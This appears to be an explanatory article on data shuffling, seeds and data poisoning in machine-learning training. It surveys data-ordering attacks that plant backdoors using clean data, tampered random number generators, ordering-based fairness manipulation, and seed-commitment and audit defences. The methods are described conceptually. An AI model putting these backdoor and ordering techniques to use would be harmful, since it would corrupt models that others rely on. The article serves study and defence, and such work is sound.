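# Predictable data shuffling and data poisoning: can knowing the seed let an attacker choose the batch?

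## How training data is shuffled and what a seed fixes

Most machine-learning models learn by stochastic gradient descent or a close relative of it. The training software shows the model one small batch of examples at a time, measures its errors, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce them. To decide which examples go into which batch, the software usually shuffles the dataset. It computes this random-looking order from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who has the seed, the program and the dataset can compute the batches in advance. Data poisoners, who slip harmful examples into training sets, might be able to use a predictable shuffle to aim those examples at particular batches.

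### Batches, epochs and the reason for shuffling

Write $\theta$ for the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters) and $L_i(\theta)$ for its loss on training example $i$, a measure of how wrong it is there. The gradient $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training steps the opposite way. Averaging the gradient over the whole dataset before every step would be exact and very slow. Training software averages over a batch instead, the group of $b$ examples used for one update:

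$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates this with 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which make 20 updates per epoch. Real runs are much bigger. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, cites a run of 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images. In batches of 256, that run made 450,000 updates. The same number of updates, each computed on the full dataset, would take 5,000 times as much computation.

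A batch gradient is an estimate of the full gradient. It is right on average if the batches are random, but any single batch "can be very far from the mean" (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021, *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*). Shuffling keeps the order of the data file from skewing the batches. Without it, a file that lists all its cat pictures before all its dog pictures would produce early batches of only cats, and the model would shift toward calling everything a cat.

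The classical theory of stochastic gradient descent assumes that each step draws its examples independently from the whole dataset, so one example might appear twice in an epoch and another not at all. In practice, data loaders shuffle the whole dataset at the start of each epoch and divide it into batches that do not overlap. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that every example appears exactly once per epoch, and this can make the updates less noisy. Liu (2026) proved in *Random Reshuffling Dominates Stochastic Gradient Descent* that for smooth convex problems (roughly, bowl-shaped ones), the convergence guarantee for reshuffling is never worse than the one for independent draws at any reasonable step size, and is strictly better when the steps are small. Earlier proofs covered only step sizes below a threshold proportional to $1/n$, where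 $n$ is the number of examples, and that threshold is far smaller than the step sizes people use. The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, which are not convex, but it gives engineers another reason to keep shuffling.

Liu describes three common ways of ordering the data, which differ in how much an outsider learns from seeing one epoch. Random reshuffling draws a new order every epoch, but a single seed fixes all of these orders if the software draws them from one generator. Single shuffling draws one order and reuses it, so a person who learns it once knows it for the whole run. Incremental gradient uses a fixed order with no randomness. Large language models often train in a single pass over their data, so each document appears in the order once, compared with ninety times for a picture in a 90-epoch ImageNet run.

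The order also affects the model that comes out, if only slightly. Take two batches with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, both measured at the starting point $\theta_1$, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the matrices of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. Running batch 1 and then batch 2 leads to

$$\theta_1 - \eta(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

plus smaller terms. Running them the other way round changes the last term to $\eta^2 H_1\, g_2$ and leaves the rest alone. Shumailov and colleagues write out the same expansion for a full epoch, where the order-dependent correction becomes a sum over all pairs of batches. Each pair contributes little when the learning rate is small, but there are a great many pairs. The algebra alone cannot tell anyone whether the total is worth an attacker's trouble.

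### Generators, seeds and states

A pseudorandom number generator (PRNG) is a deterministic algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *PRNG* defines this as appearing random "according to specified statistical tests". As it runs, the generator keeps a set of numbers in memory, called its state, which determines every later output. The same seed and the same code always produce the same sequence.

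A training run's seed fixes more than the shuffle. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, a study of randomness in machine-learning software, note that someone who obtains the seed can derive the model's initial weights, the batch order and the dropout masks (the record of which parts of the network training switches off at random). Experimenters rely on this reproducibility. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which planted backdoors in models of DNA, used the same seed, 1234, for all its runs of one model, Evo 2. Apart from the poison swapped into some runs, every run therefore saw the same examples at every training step.

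Some generators are cryptographically secure, meaning that nobody can feasibly predict the next output from earlier ones. Prabhu and colleagues state this formally as the requirement that no efficient algorithm can tell the output apart from true randomness. The generators that training software commonly uses do not meet this standard. One of them is the Mersenne Twister, whose state an observer can reconstruct from enough of its outputs. The guarantee of a secure generator holds only while the seed stays secret, a condition that NIST includes in its definition. A developer who publishes the seed along with the code and the data therefore reveals the full order, even if the generator is cryptographically secure.

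### One shuffle by hand

The standard way to shuffle a list is the Fisher–Yates method, which Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates published in 1938 for use with pencil, paper and a table of random numbers. The computer version starts at the last position and works toward the first. At each position, it draws a random position from those not yet settled, including the current one, and swaps the two items. The example below shuffles five items, A B C D E, with positions counted from 0 and random draws of 1, 3, 0 and 1.

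| Position to settle | Possible draws | Draw | What happens | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 4 | 1 | E and B swap | A E C D B |
| 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 | D stays put | A E C D B |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 | C and A swap | C E A D B |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | E stays put | C E A D B |

Position 0 takes the one remaining item, C, so the shuffled list is C E A D B. With a batch size of two, the batches are (C, E), (A, D) and a short last batch, (B).

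Only the draws in the table are random, so anyone who repeats the procedure with 1, 3, 0, 1 gets the same three batches. The same seed can still produce different batches if the code differs, for example if a program works from the first position up or uses another rule to turn the generator's raw output into draws. Changing the data can also change the batches. With a sixth item, F, the procedure would start at position 5 with a draw between 0 and 5, and each number from the generator would then move a different item than before.

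If every draw is fair, all $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 = 120$ orders of the five items are equally likely. As a list grows, its possible orders soon outnumber the possible seeds. A 32-bit seed has $2^{32}$ possible values, about 4.3 billion, which is fewer than the number of orders of 13 items. A pack of 52 cards has 52! possible orders, about $2^{225.6}$. Each seed value leads to one order, so a program that shuffles the pack after setting a 32-bit seed can produce at most $2^{32}$ of them, or about one in $2^{193}$. The 1.28 million images of ImageNet have roughly $2^{24{,}000{,}000}$ orders. A generator with a bigger state doesn't help if the seed stays small, because the seed decides which state the generator starts from. The Mersenne Twister has 19,937 bits of state, enough in principle to cover every order of 2,080 items, but with a 32-bit seed it can start from only $2^{32}$ states.

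When only four billion orders are reachable, a computer can search them all, so Prabhu and colleagues say that where security matters the seed should be secret and come from a large range. To recognise the order a run used, the person searching would still need to have observed something about that run.

### Poisoning, and the difference between predicting and controlling

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the catalogue's example, the trigger is a small square of white pixels. The poisoned model labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives the attacker's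 label to any picture containing the square. Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Vassilev and colleagues list "training data control" and "source code control" as separate capabilities, and give the random number generator as an example of something an attacker with source code control might modify. A poisoner who uploads a picture to a website that someone later scrapes has only a little training data control. If they also know the seed, they may be able to predict the order of the examples, but they would need access to the training system to control that order and choose which batch the picture goes into.

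Shumailov and colleagues assumed an attacker whose code sits in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager or the software that samples the data, and who rearranges examples on their way to the model without altering them. An image classifier that normally reached 90.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, reached only 26% to 31% when the attacker rearranged which examples shared a batch. This work, which people cite as evidence that data order is dangerous, supports that claim only for an attacker who can change the order. It doesn't show what someone could do by only computing the order, because every attack in it depends on rearranging the data.

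Prabhu and colleagues put the ability to "predict or manipulate the seed values" under one heading in their list of attacks. That is reasonable for a list of things to defend, but predicting a seed does not change the training run. An attacker who can replace the seed has weak control over the data order, because they can only select from the orders that seeds can produce, not design their own. Replacing the seed also requires some access to the victim's settings or software.

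The same care applies to experiments that insert poison at chosen points in training. In *Poisoning the Genome*, a second seed, 42, determined which positions in the training sequence received poisoned samples. The experimenters could do this because they controlled the training run, so their results can show what poison does once it is in place, but not how an outsider would get it there.

### What batch-targeted poisoning would need

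An attacker with no access to the training system can use a predictable shuffle to place an example in a chosen batch only if four conditions all hold.

1. The attacker learns the order. This takes the seed or the generator's state, and also the code and enough knowledge of the dataset to repeat the shuffle.
2. The attacker knows which slot their own example will occupy. A shuffle rearranges numbered slots. Knowing that item 4,107 goes into batch 12 is useless to somebody who cannot tell which example will be item 4,107 when training starts.
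3. The attacker can insert the example without upsetting the order. As the sixth item showed, adding to the list can change where everything else goes, and the prediction with it.
4. The attacker gains something from the position. If poison works about as well wherever it lands, the first three conditions buy nothing.

A poisoner may not need to know the batch. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports a test that separates the effect of order from that of poison. In one set of runs, the attack moved selected clean examples to the front of the training sequence without changing data or labels. Accuracy fell, but the model kept learning. In another set, the attack used poisoned examples without choosing the order, and the accuracy losses were still substantial after five epochs. These results concern overall accuracy, and a backdoor may behave differently.

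Researchers have studied the steps of this attack separately, but as of December 2026 nobody has published a demonstration of the whole attack. The following sections examine the evidence for each of the four conditions.

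## The case that training randomness is a security matter

Shumailov and colleagues, who first called the training shuffle a security problem, took the idea from cryptography, where attackers have long guessed or rigged other people's random numbers. They write that "stochastic gradient descent, like cryptography, depends on randomness", and warn that a rigged generator could sabotage training as surely as it could compromise a payment system. They want developers to be able to show where the randomness that selects their batches came from, and they complain that hardly anyone tests or enforces this.

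The team gave a plainer example on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge. Suppose a company wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system but also wants to claim it was trained fairly. The company could assemble data that represent the whole population, then start the training on ten rich men and ten poor women. An auditor who checked only the dataset would find nothing wrong.

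### An attacker inside the data pipeline

Shumailov and colleagues describe their threat model as one of the strongest in the literature. The attacker controls the order of the data, so does not need to predict it, but may know very little else. In the "black-box" version, the attacker has no access to the model and has never seen the dataset.

During the first epoch, the black-box attacker passes the data along unchanged, records it, and trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. After that, the attacker uses the surrogate's losses to estimate how hard each example is for the victim's model, and delivers the data in an order based on difficulty. The experiments used four orderings: easy to hard, hard to easy, and two that alternate between the extremes. The surrogate can be much weaker than the victim's model. LeNet-5, a network design from 1998, was good enough to attack ResNet-18,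 a far more capable image classifier.

The attacker can reorder whole batches or reshuffle individual examples between them. With the batches from the hand shuffle above, (C, E), (A, D) and (B), reordering can put (A, D) before (C, E) but leaves the pairs intact. Reshuffling breaks up the pairs, so C might share a batch with D, and A with E.

The two-batch expansion in the previous section extends to a whole epoch. With $N$ batches, whose gradients $g_j$ and second-derivative matrices $H_j$ are all measured at the starting point, the parameters end up at

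$$\theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k + \dots$$

The first sum is the same for every order, and it stays the same if the attacker moves examples between batches, as long as the batches are equal in size and every example appears once. So the attacker can do damage only through the double sum and the terms after it. Each entry in the double sum combines the gradient of an earlier batch with the curvature of a later one, so it changes when the two trade places. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which make 1,563 batches of 32 and about 1.2 million such pairs.

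This explains why order can matter but is a poor guide to how much, so the case rests on the measured results. Each further term can be larger than the last by a factor of roughly $\eta N$ times the curvature. The CIFAR-10 experiments used a learning rate of 0.1, so $\eta N$ was about 156. Unless the loss surface is very flat, the correction terms outgrow the main term and the series stops being useful. Those runs also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, which the formula doesn't cover. Shumailov and colleagues don't compute the double sum during their attack because it would take too long. They sort examples by loss instead, reasoning that badly predicted examples tend to have large gradients.

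The table gives test accuracy in the main experiments, with the range across the four sorting rules. AG News is a collection of news stories that the model classifies by topic, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Normal shuffle | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
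| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

If anything, the CIFAR-10 reshuffling figures understate the damage. They come from the best model in each run, which appeared at the end of the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing. In almost all later epochs, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing.

Reordering batches does much less damage when the batches change every epoch. The 78% figure comes from runs in which the attacker kept reusing the batches collected in the first epoch. The 2021 preprint by Shumailov and colleagues has a longer set of results, including runs that drew new batches every epoch. Reordering those batches left CIFAR-10 accuracy between 89.4% and 90.3%, barely below normal. Under the same conditions, reshuffling examples between batches cut accuracy to 35% with one sorting rule and 11% with another. Ordinary data loaders also make new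 batches every epoch, so which examples share a batch matters much more than the order of the batches.

A short attack can also have a lasting effect. In one set of runs, Shumailov and colleagues interfered only in the tenth of 100 epochs. Under one of the milder rules, the model was still about three points behind at epoch 100. Other experiments have found weaker effects. In the ordering test in *Let the Neurons Die*, for example, the model kept learning throughout.

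### Harm from clean data

Lower accuracy is easy to notice, and a developer can respond by retraining the model. A backdoor is more worrying because the model seems to work normally. Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors without training the model on any images that contained the trigger.

One attack relied on the fact that an update depends only on the sum of the gradients in a batch, so two quite different batches can push the model in nearly the same direction. The attackers computed the update that images with a trigger would cause, then searched the ordinary training set for images that would together cause a similar one. The model learned to respond to the trigger even though none of its training images contained it.

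This attack had a success rate of 91% ± 13 with access to the model and 68% ± 19 without it. Ordinary poisoning, which puts the trigger into the training images, succeeded over 99% of the time. Accuracy on normal images barely changed.

Each clean-data figure is the best result for that kind of attacker, and the two come from different batch sizes. At the batch size that gave 91% with model access, the black-box attacker reached 56%. The ± values are standard deviations across target classes, so some classes were much easier to backdoor than others. All of these figures are for one trigger, a flag-like pattern spread over the whole image. For a second trigger, nine white lines at the top of the image, the success rate was at most 34% with model access and 18% without, compared with about 10% by chance.

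To build the backdoor batches, the attacker could also repeat some examples and leave others out. That changes the first sum in the expansion as well as the double sum, so this is closer to editing the dataset than to shuffling it. No seed could reproduce it, because a shuffle uses every example exactly once.

Wisdom, Gokhale and colleagues (2023), in *Mole Recruitment*, also damaged a classifier using only genuine, correctly labelled images. Their "moles" are training examples of one class that look most like another, such as trucks that resemble cars. They trained a finished classifier further on 100 moles plus 100 random images from each of the other classes, which on CIFAR-10 took about two updates. When the moles were cats that resembled dogs, accuracy on dogs fell by 52 percentage points.

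That was close to the worst case. Most pairs of classes were barely affected, and the targeted class lost 2.7 points on average. More importantly, Wisdom and colleagues concede that a developer who trains on a fixed dataset can avoid the attack "by simply shuffling the training data". A shuffle with a known seed scatters the moles just as well as one with a secret seed. It would stop protecting the model only if the attacker could place the moles in slots that the shuffle later brings together.

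They consider the attack practical in continual learning, where a model keeps training on new material as it arrives and the moles can come in with the latest task. In those experiments, the typical targeted class lost up to 49% of its previous accuracy when the training method kept no old examples, and up to 21% when it kept some. An attacker in that setting needs to influence what arrives and when, but doesn't need the seed.

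### Rigged generators

An attacker might leave the data pipeline alone and tamper with the random numbers instead. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tried this on randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer. The user adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts how often the model gives its most common answer. If that share is at least $p$, the certified radius, meaning the size of change the answer can withstand, is

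$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The guarantee holds only if the noise follows a normal distribution.

Dahiya and colleagues altered PCG64, the default random number generator in the numerical library NumPy, to slightly distort the distribution of the noise it produced. Their most effective change flipped the bit that decides whether a noise value is positive or negative in some of the 64-bit outputs. At full strength, every value came out positive. Among images that received the same label with and without tampering, 28% got a certified radius at least one and a half times too large. In the worst case, the radius was 81 times too large.

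The formula shows how such an extreme ratio can arise. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a true share of 51% gives a radius of only 0.006. If bad noise pushes the measured share to 99%, the radius becomes 0.58, about 93 times larger. Huge ratios are easiest to produce when the correct radius is close to zero, so the 28% is a better measure of the harm.

Dahiya and colleagues also stress that the tampering is hard to detect, though this depends on the version. They ran NIST's standard randomness tests on 1,000 streams of a million bits each. The version behind the factor of 81 failed the simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, every time. Milder versions, which still exaggerated the radius by as much as 18 times, became reliably detectable only in streams longer than about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for the relevant tests is 100 bits, so a developer could follow the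 guidance and miss them.

They admit that an attacker with access to the generator may seem unrealistic, but cite a historical case. In the 2000s, the US National Security Agency pushed the generator Dual EC DRBG into official standards, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its cryptography libraries. Outside researchers suspected a backdoor early on. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirmed that the agency had a secret programme to weaken encryption standards.

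The Dual EC backdoor is good evidence that a capable attacker will target a random number generator, but it applies less directly to training. The backdoor allowed the generator's makers to predict its output, which can be enough in cryptography because the output may be the secret key. Someone who predicts the order of the training examples still has to find a way to use it. Dahiya and colleagues themselves note that cryptographers want outputs nobody can predict, while machine learning needs outputs with the right distribution.

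### Where a known seed fits in

Dahiya and colleagues knew of only two earlier attacks that exploited randomness in machine learning: the batch-ordering attack and one on data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring of training images. By 2026, Prabhu and colleagues had enough material for a taxonomy, which separates existing weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with little effort from supply-chain attacks, in which someone deliberately corrupts software that the victim relies on. They surveyed frameworks and found existing weaknesses, such as seeds taken from the system clock, and they built a tool called RNGGuard to replace unsafe generators.

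Prabhu and colleagues sort attacks by target, which can be the source of the seed, the libraries that a framework depends on, or the framework itself. For corrupted libraries and frameworks, they list five kinds of harm: worse performance, lost privacy, unfairness, backdoors and false robustness. For the seed source they list only the first three, so even the most complete statement of the case does not include backdoors among the things an attacker can achieve through the seed alone.

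Knowing a seed does the most harm to privacy. Differential privacy protects people in a dataset by adding random noise to what the system reveals, and anyone who can recompute the noise can subtract it without tampering with the system. Prabhu and colleagues describe how this could happen in TensorFlow Federated, a library for training one model across many users' devices, when its noise seed comes from the server's clock. If a participant can narrow the server's start time to a ten-second window, about ten million microsecond values remain, few enough for a computer to try them all.

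Prabhu and colleagues warn that a seed reveals the batch order, initial weights and dropout masks, which makes possible attacks already in the literature. They cite the ordering attacks of Shumailov and colleagues, an attack that manipulates the dropout masks, and another that manipulates the initial weights. In each of these, the attacker controls the random choices, so none shows what an outsider could gain from only knowing them.

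The claim about fairness has better support. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network on US census data to predict who has a high income, and measured how unequally its errors fell on women and men. This gap rose and fell from epoch to epoch in almost the same pattern across 50 runs with the same shuffles but different starting weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. The correlation was 0.04 when 50 runs had the same starting weights but different shuffles.

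The most recent batches had the strongest influence on fairness. When Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 saved models with different histories on the same final batches, the models' fairness scores converged. This counts somewhat against the credit-scoring example, which puts the rigged batches at the start. In a long training run, later batches would probably erase the bias from a rigged start but not from rigged final batches.

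They also widened the gap on purpose. For one extra epoch, they reordered the data so that the last batches had three times as many low earners as high earners among the women, and moved the leftover examples to the front. The dataset was the same and overall accuracy hardly changed, but the model became less fair. This happened even with two training methods designed to reduce such gaps, though one limited the damage.

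That experiment required full control of the order, but Ganesh and colleagues found a weaker effect without it. They replayed batches from ordinary random shuffles that had happened to leave another model unusually fair or unfair, and the 1,000 models shifted in the same direction. They also found that the more seeds they tried, the fairer their best model was. A developer who can try many seeds and report only one can therefore influence the model's fairness in either direction using only ordinary shuffles. These results come from small networks that went through the same data hundreds of times, so a large language model that sees each document once may behave differently.

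### Why not just change the data?

*Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, objects to the ordering attacks by suggesting that anyone who can get in and rearrange the data "should be able to change the data too". Changing the data is also more effective, judging by the 99% success rate of ordinary poisoning.

Shumailov and colleagues point out that different parties may run the disks, the storage network and the training code of a large project, and these parties don't all have the same powers. If the developer keeps a digital fingerprint of every file, a storage operator cannot alter a picture without being caught, but could still deliver it late. A commenter on the blog makes a similar point about a model that learns from Wikipedia. The developer might check that every page is present and that nobody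 has added anything, but a malicious reading order would pass both checks.

The best-known reply comes from another commenter, who imagines a contributor to a software project proposing an update described as "make training more reproducible". The update adds one line, which sets the seed to a particular number. Reviewers see such lines constantly and have good reason to welcome them. The commenter argues that anyone with the original files can detect edited data, while a harmful data order is nearly impossible to spot afterwards. A third reader doubts this, since developers routinely watch accuracy from batch to batch and could also track simple statistics such as the average brightness of the images. Attacks that sort examples by difficulty would probably produce unusual patterns in these measurements.

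The reply establishes that a malicious seed could get through code review, but it goes too far in suggesting that the new seed could break training or plant a backdoor, because nobody has shown a seed that does either. The damaging orders in the experiments were highly organised, whereas seeds produce ordinary-looking shuffles. The most harmful order in the one-epoch attack, for example, used batches that each contained a single class. On CIFAR-10, a random batch of 32 has about a $10^{-31}$ chance of containing only one class. Searching 100 epochs of shuffles from each of the 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would cover fewer than $10^{15}$ batches, so an attacker could not expect to find even one single-class batch. With 64-bit seeds, the expected number is still below one in a million, and no computer could carry out the search.

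A seed that someone picked to widen a fairness gap is easier to believe in, because ordinary shuffles already differ enough to produce one.

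## The case for fixed and open seeds

Developers usually fix a seed so that they can repeat a training run, and rarely with security in mind. Some also publish the seed so that other people can repeat the run. Keeping it secret would make the training harder for others to check, which would also help a dishonest developer. Several research groups have therefore designed training schemes in which outsiders can check the order of the data.

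### What a recorded seed is good for

The 90-epoch ImageNet run described earlier makes 5,000 updates per epoch. Suppose it crashes 2,000 updates into an epoch. If the software restarts with a fresh shuffle and runs the remaining 3,000 updates, about a quarter of the images will come up twice in that epoch and another quarter won't come up at all. With the seed, the software can recompute the interrupted order and continue from batch 2,001. The seed also helps when the loss suddenly jumps, because an engineer can find and inspect the 256 images in that batch.

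*Reproducibility* (2026), from the training framework PyTorch, recommends deterministic programs for experiments, debugging and regression testing (checking that a code change hasn't broken anything). However, it warns that "completely reproducible results are not guaranteed" across releases or platforms, and that a CPU and a GPU may produce different results from the same seed.

Some of the variation between runs comes from rounding. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and some GPU routines don't add in a fixed order unless the user forces them to. Shuffling a list of positions involves no rounding, so two runs with the same seed and software use identical batches even if they end with slightly different weights. This noise therefore doesn't hide the batch order.

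Software updates can change the order a seed produces, though. In the manual for Python 3.14's random module, archived as Debian's *random.rst*, the developers promise that an old seed will keep producing the same basic stream of random numbers, but they don't promise the same for shuffling. Anyone who wants to repeat a shuffle later should therefore record the software version along with the seed.

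A published data order also lets outsiders study models they didn't train. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested whether language models remember the text they have just read better than the rest of their training data. They could run the test on the Pythia models because the research group EleutherAI had published the exact order of the training data. They found the effect, and it was clearer in the larger models.

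All these uses require somebody to record the seed, but none requires the public to know it before training ends. *Bit generators*, from the documentation of the numerical library NumPy, recommends that a program by default draw fresh randomness from the operating system for every run and log it. This keeps most of the benefits, because anyone with the log can repeat a run even though each run is different. Reproducibility is therefore a good reason to keep a record of the seed, but it does little to justify putting a predictable one in a public script before training starts.

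### What the generators' makers disclaim

The maintainers of these generators don't claim that they are secure. Python's developers call the Mersenne Twister "completely unsuitable for cryptographic purposes". NumPy's *Random sampling* describes its generators as tools for statistical modelling and simulation, and refers anyone with a security need to Python's secrets module. PyTorch's reproducibility page covers only repeatability and has no security warning.

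A defender of fixed seeds can answer that these warnings concern a different use. The secrets module grew out of a complaint by Theo de Raadt, founder of the operating system OpenBSD, that programmers were using the Mersenne Twister for passwords, security tokens and session keys. A predicted shuffle, as in the comparison with Dual EC, is not immediately useful in the way a predicted password is.

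That is a fair distinction, but it assumes that nobody can find a harmful use for the order. If someone does, a warning in the manual is unlikely to stop developers from shuffling with an insecure generator, judging by the history of Python's secrets module. The manual already carried a warning when the module was proposed, but supporters argued in the proposal that the standard library still made serious security mistakes too easy.

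### The boundary around the dataset

A stronger defence is that security depends on who can write to the dataset, and hardly at all on who knows its order. Predicting every batch doesn't let an outsider poison the model if they can't add or change examples. An attacker who can add examples doesn't need the prediction, because the model trains on every example once per epoch whatever the seed. If an attacker poisons 100 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the model trains on all 100 in every epoch, and a secret seed hides only which batches contain them. On this view, developers should focus on checking where data come from and who can edit them.

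A poisoner can still do harm by ordinary means even if nobody can tamper with the data order. Work on securing the order supports this part of the argument. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, a system that stops the developer from choosing the order, but lists data poisoning as one of the system's two major limitations. Choi and colleagues, who designed another way to fix the order, say their method can't detect inserted backdoors.

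Hiding the order may still be useful. When a developer scrapes a dataset from the web, a great many people can write to it, and the developer can't vet them all. The risk then depends on how much damage each poisoned example does. If 10 well-placed examples could do as much damage as 100 scattered ones, knowing the order would help an attacker and hiding it would be a real defence. The boundary argument therefore depends on position making little difference, which experiments can test.

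### When the developer is the suspect

A regulator or customer may have reason to distrust a model's developer. Choi and colleagues consider a developer who trained a model on forbidden material, such as text about writing cyberattacks, and wants to hide it. The developer gives an auditor a false training record that includes a dataset, the settings and code, and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). The auditor lacks the resources to repeat the whole run.

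A developer who can choose the starting weights and the data order can forge such a record fairly easily. They could claim that training began at weights already close to the final ones. Or they could invent examples, or rearrange real ones as Shumailov and colleagues did, so that each update moves the model toward the final weights.

Choi and colleagues take away both choices by computing the seed from the data:

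1. The developer settles on a dataset of examples $d_1, \dots, d_a$, listed in some initial order.
2. The developer computes a hash of each example, $h_i = H(d_i)$. A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns any file into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated fingerprint.
3. The developer joins the fingerprints together, adds a 32-bit random number $s_{rand}$, and hashes the result to get the seed:

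$$s = H(h_1, h_2, \dots, h_a, s_{rand})$$

4. A public generator $G_r$ turns the seed into the starting weights, $W_0 = G_r(s)$. Another public generator, $G_p$, turns it into the data order, $S = G_p(s)$.
5. The developer sets aside the last examples in that order for validation, trains on the others in sequence, and saves checkpoints.

This is a form of seed commitment, which fixes the seed so that nobody can change it and others can check it later. An auditor who has $s_{rand}$ and either the data or just their hashes can repeat the calculation and confirm that the starting weights match.

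In the hand shuffle of A, B, C, D and E, replacing C with a different picture would not change the order, because an ordinary shuffle depends only on positions. Under this scheme, the new picture would change the seed, which would change the order and the starting weights. The developer therefore can't train on one dataset and later record a more innocent one.

The scheme also blocks examples designed to push the model in a particular direction. To design one, the developer would have to know which batch it will land in and what the model's weights will be by then. Both depend on the seed, which depends on the finished example. Choi and colleagues concede that an example that pushed the model the same way regardless of its weights would get around this, but they knew of no way to make one.

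Their case against forged starting points is less complete. A developer might try seed after seed, hoping that honest training from one would end at the weights they need. Choi and colleagues argue this is hopeless because a network has many equivalent versions. A layer of 20 neurons can be arranged in $20!$ ways, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, without changing what the network computes. Training from a random start is equally likely to end at any of these arrangements, so it will almost never end at the required one. The argument fails for simple linear models, in which every start leads to the same solution. It also assumes that the equivalent versions lie far apart, which Choi and colleagues don't prove.

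### Checking that the developer followed the order

A developer could calculate the right order and then ignore it. To catch this, Choi and colleagues use the memory effect they found in Pythia and other models. They measure how well a model with weights $W$ has memorised an example $d$ by comparing its loss on that example with its average loss on the validation set:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average validation loss} - \text{loss on } d$$

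This number usually jumps between the checkpoint before the model trains on an example and the checkpoint after. For each stretch of training between two checkpoints, the auditor samples examples that the claimed order places there and counts how many show a bigger jump than the median for the whole training set. If the claimed order is false, each example has an even chance of exceeding the median, so 65 or more out of 100 would do so only about 0.2% of the time.

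The test takes little compute. It is one of a set of checks that sample 1% of the examples and need about four loss calculations for each. Each calculation takes about a third as much compute as training on the example, so the checks total 1.3% of the original computation. Retraining any suspicious stretches takes additional compute.

The test can show which stretch of training used an example, but not which batch. In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, which used the small language model GPT-2, each stretch contained 1,000 batches. A developer who moved examples among those batches would pass the test, and the auditor would have to rerun the stretch to have a chance of noticing. This gap is important because the most damaging attack by Shumailov and colleagues moved examples between batches.

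Other kinds of forgery need other tests. A developer might combine checkpoints from two runs or train on extra, unrecorded data. The auditor looks for sudden jumps in the weights and retrains the stretches where they occur. Choi and colleagues admit that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would escape detection. The method also can't cover reinforcement learning, in which the data are generated during training.

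The developer still chooses one number, $s_{rand}$, which Choi and colleagues include so that a developer can run several experiments with different seeds on the same data. Changing a comma in one document would also produce a new seed. Neither method lets the developer design a data order, but the developer could train several models and submit the one they like best. Seed commitment of this kind therefore doesn't rule out the rigged fairness results discussed earlier, but it increases the computation needed to produce them, because every attempt requires another training run.

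### Other ways to take the choice away

Choi and colleagues' auditor has to see the data, the code and the weights, which many companies would refuse to hand over. ZKAudit avoids this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove they did a calculation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example, like a sealed fingerprint, and sorts the commitments by value so that the original order of the files no longer matters. A public source of time-stamped random bits then sets the training order, and the developer publishes proofs that every update followed it.

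If no such public source is available, the developer can derive the seed from the commitments themselves by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, called the Merkle root, is left. This is somewhat weaker than using public random bits that appear only after the commitments, which give the developer one draw. With a Merkle root, a developer who dislikes the resulting order could alter one example and get a new seed.

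ZKAudit's proofs are slow to generate. For one image classifier, proving a single training step on a single image took 47 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, though checking the proof took only 10 milliseconds.

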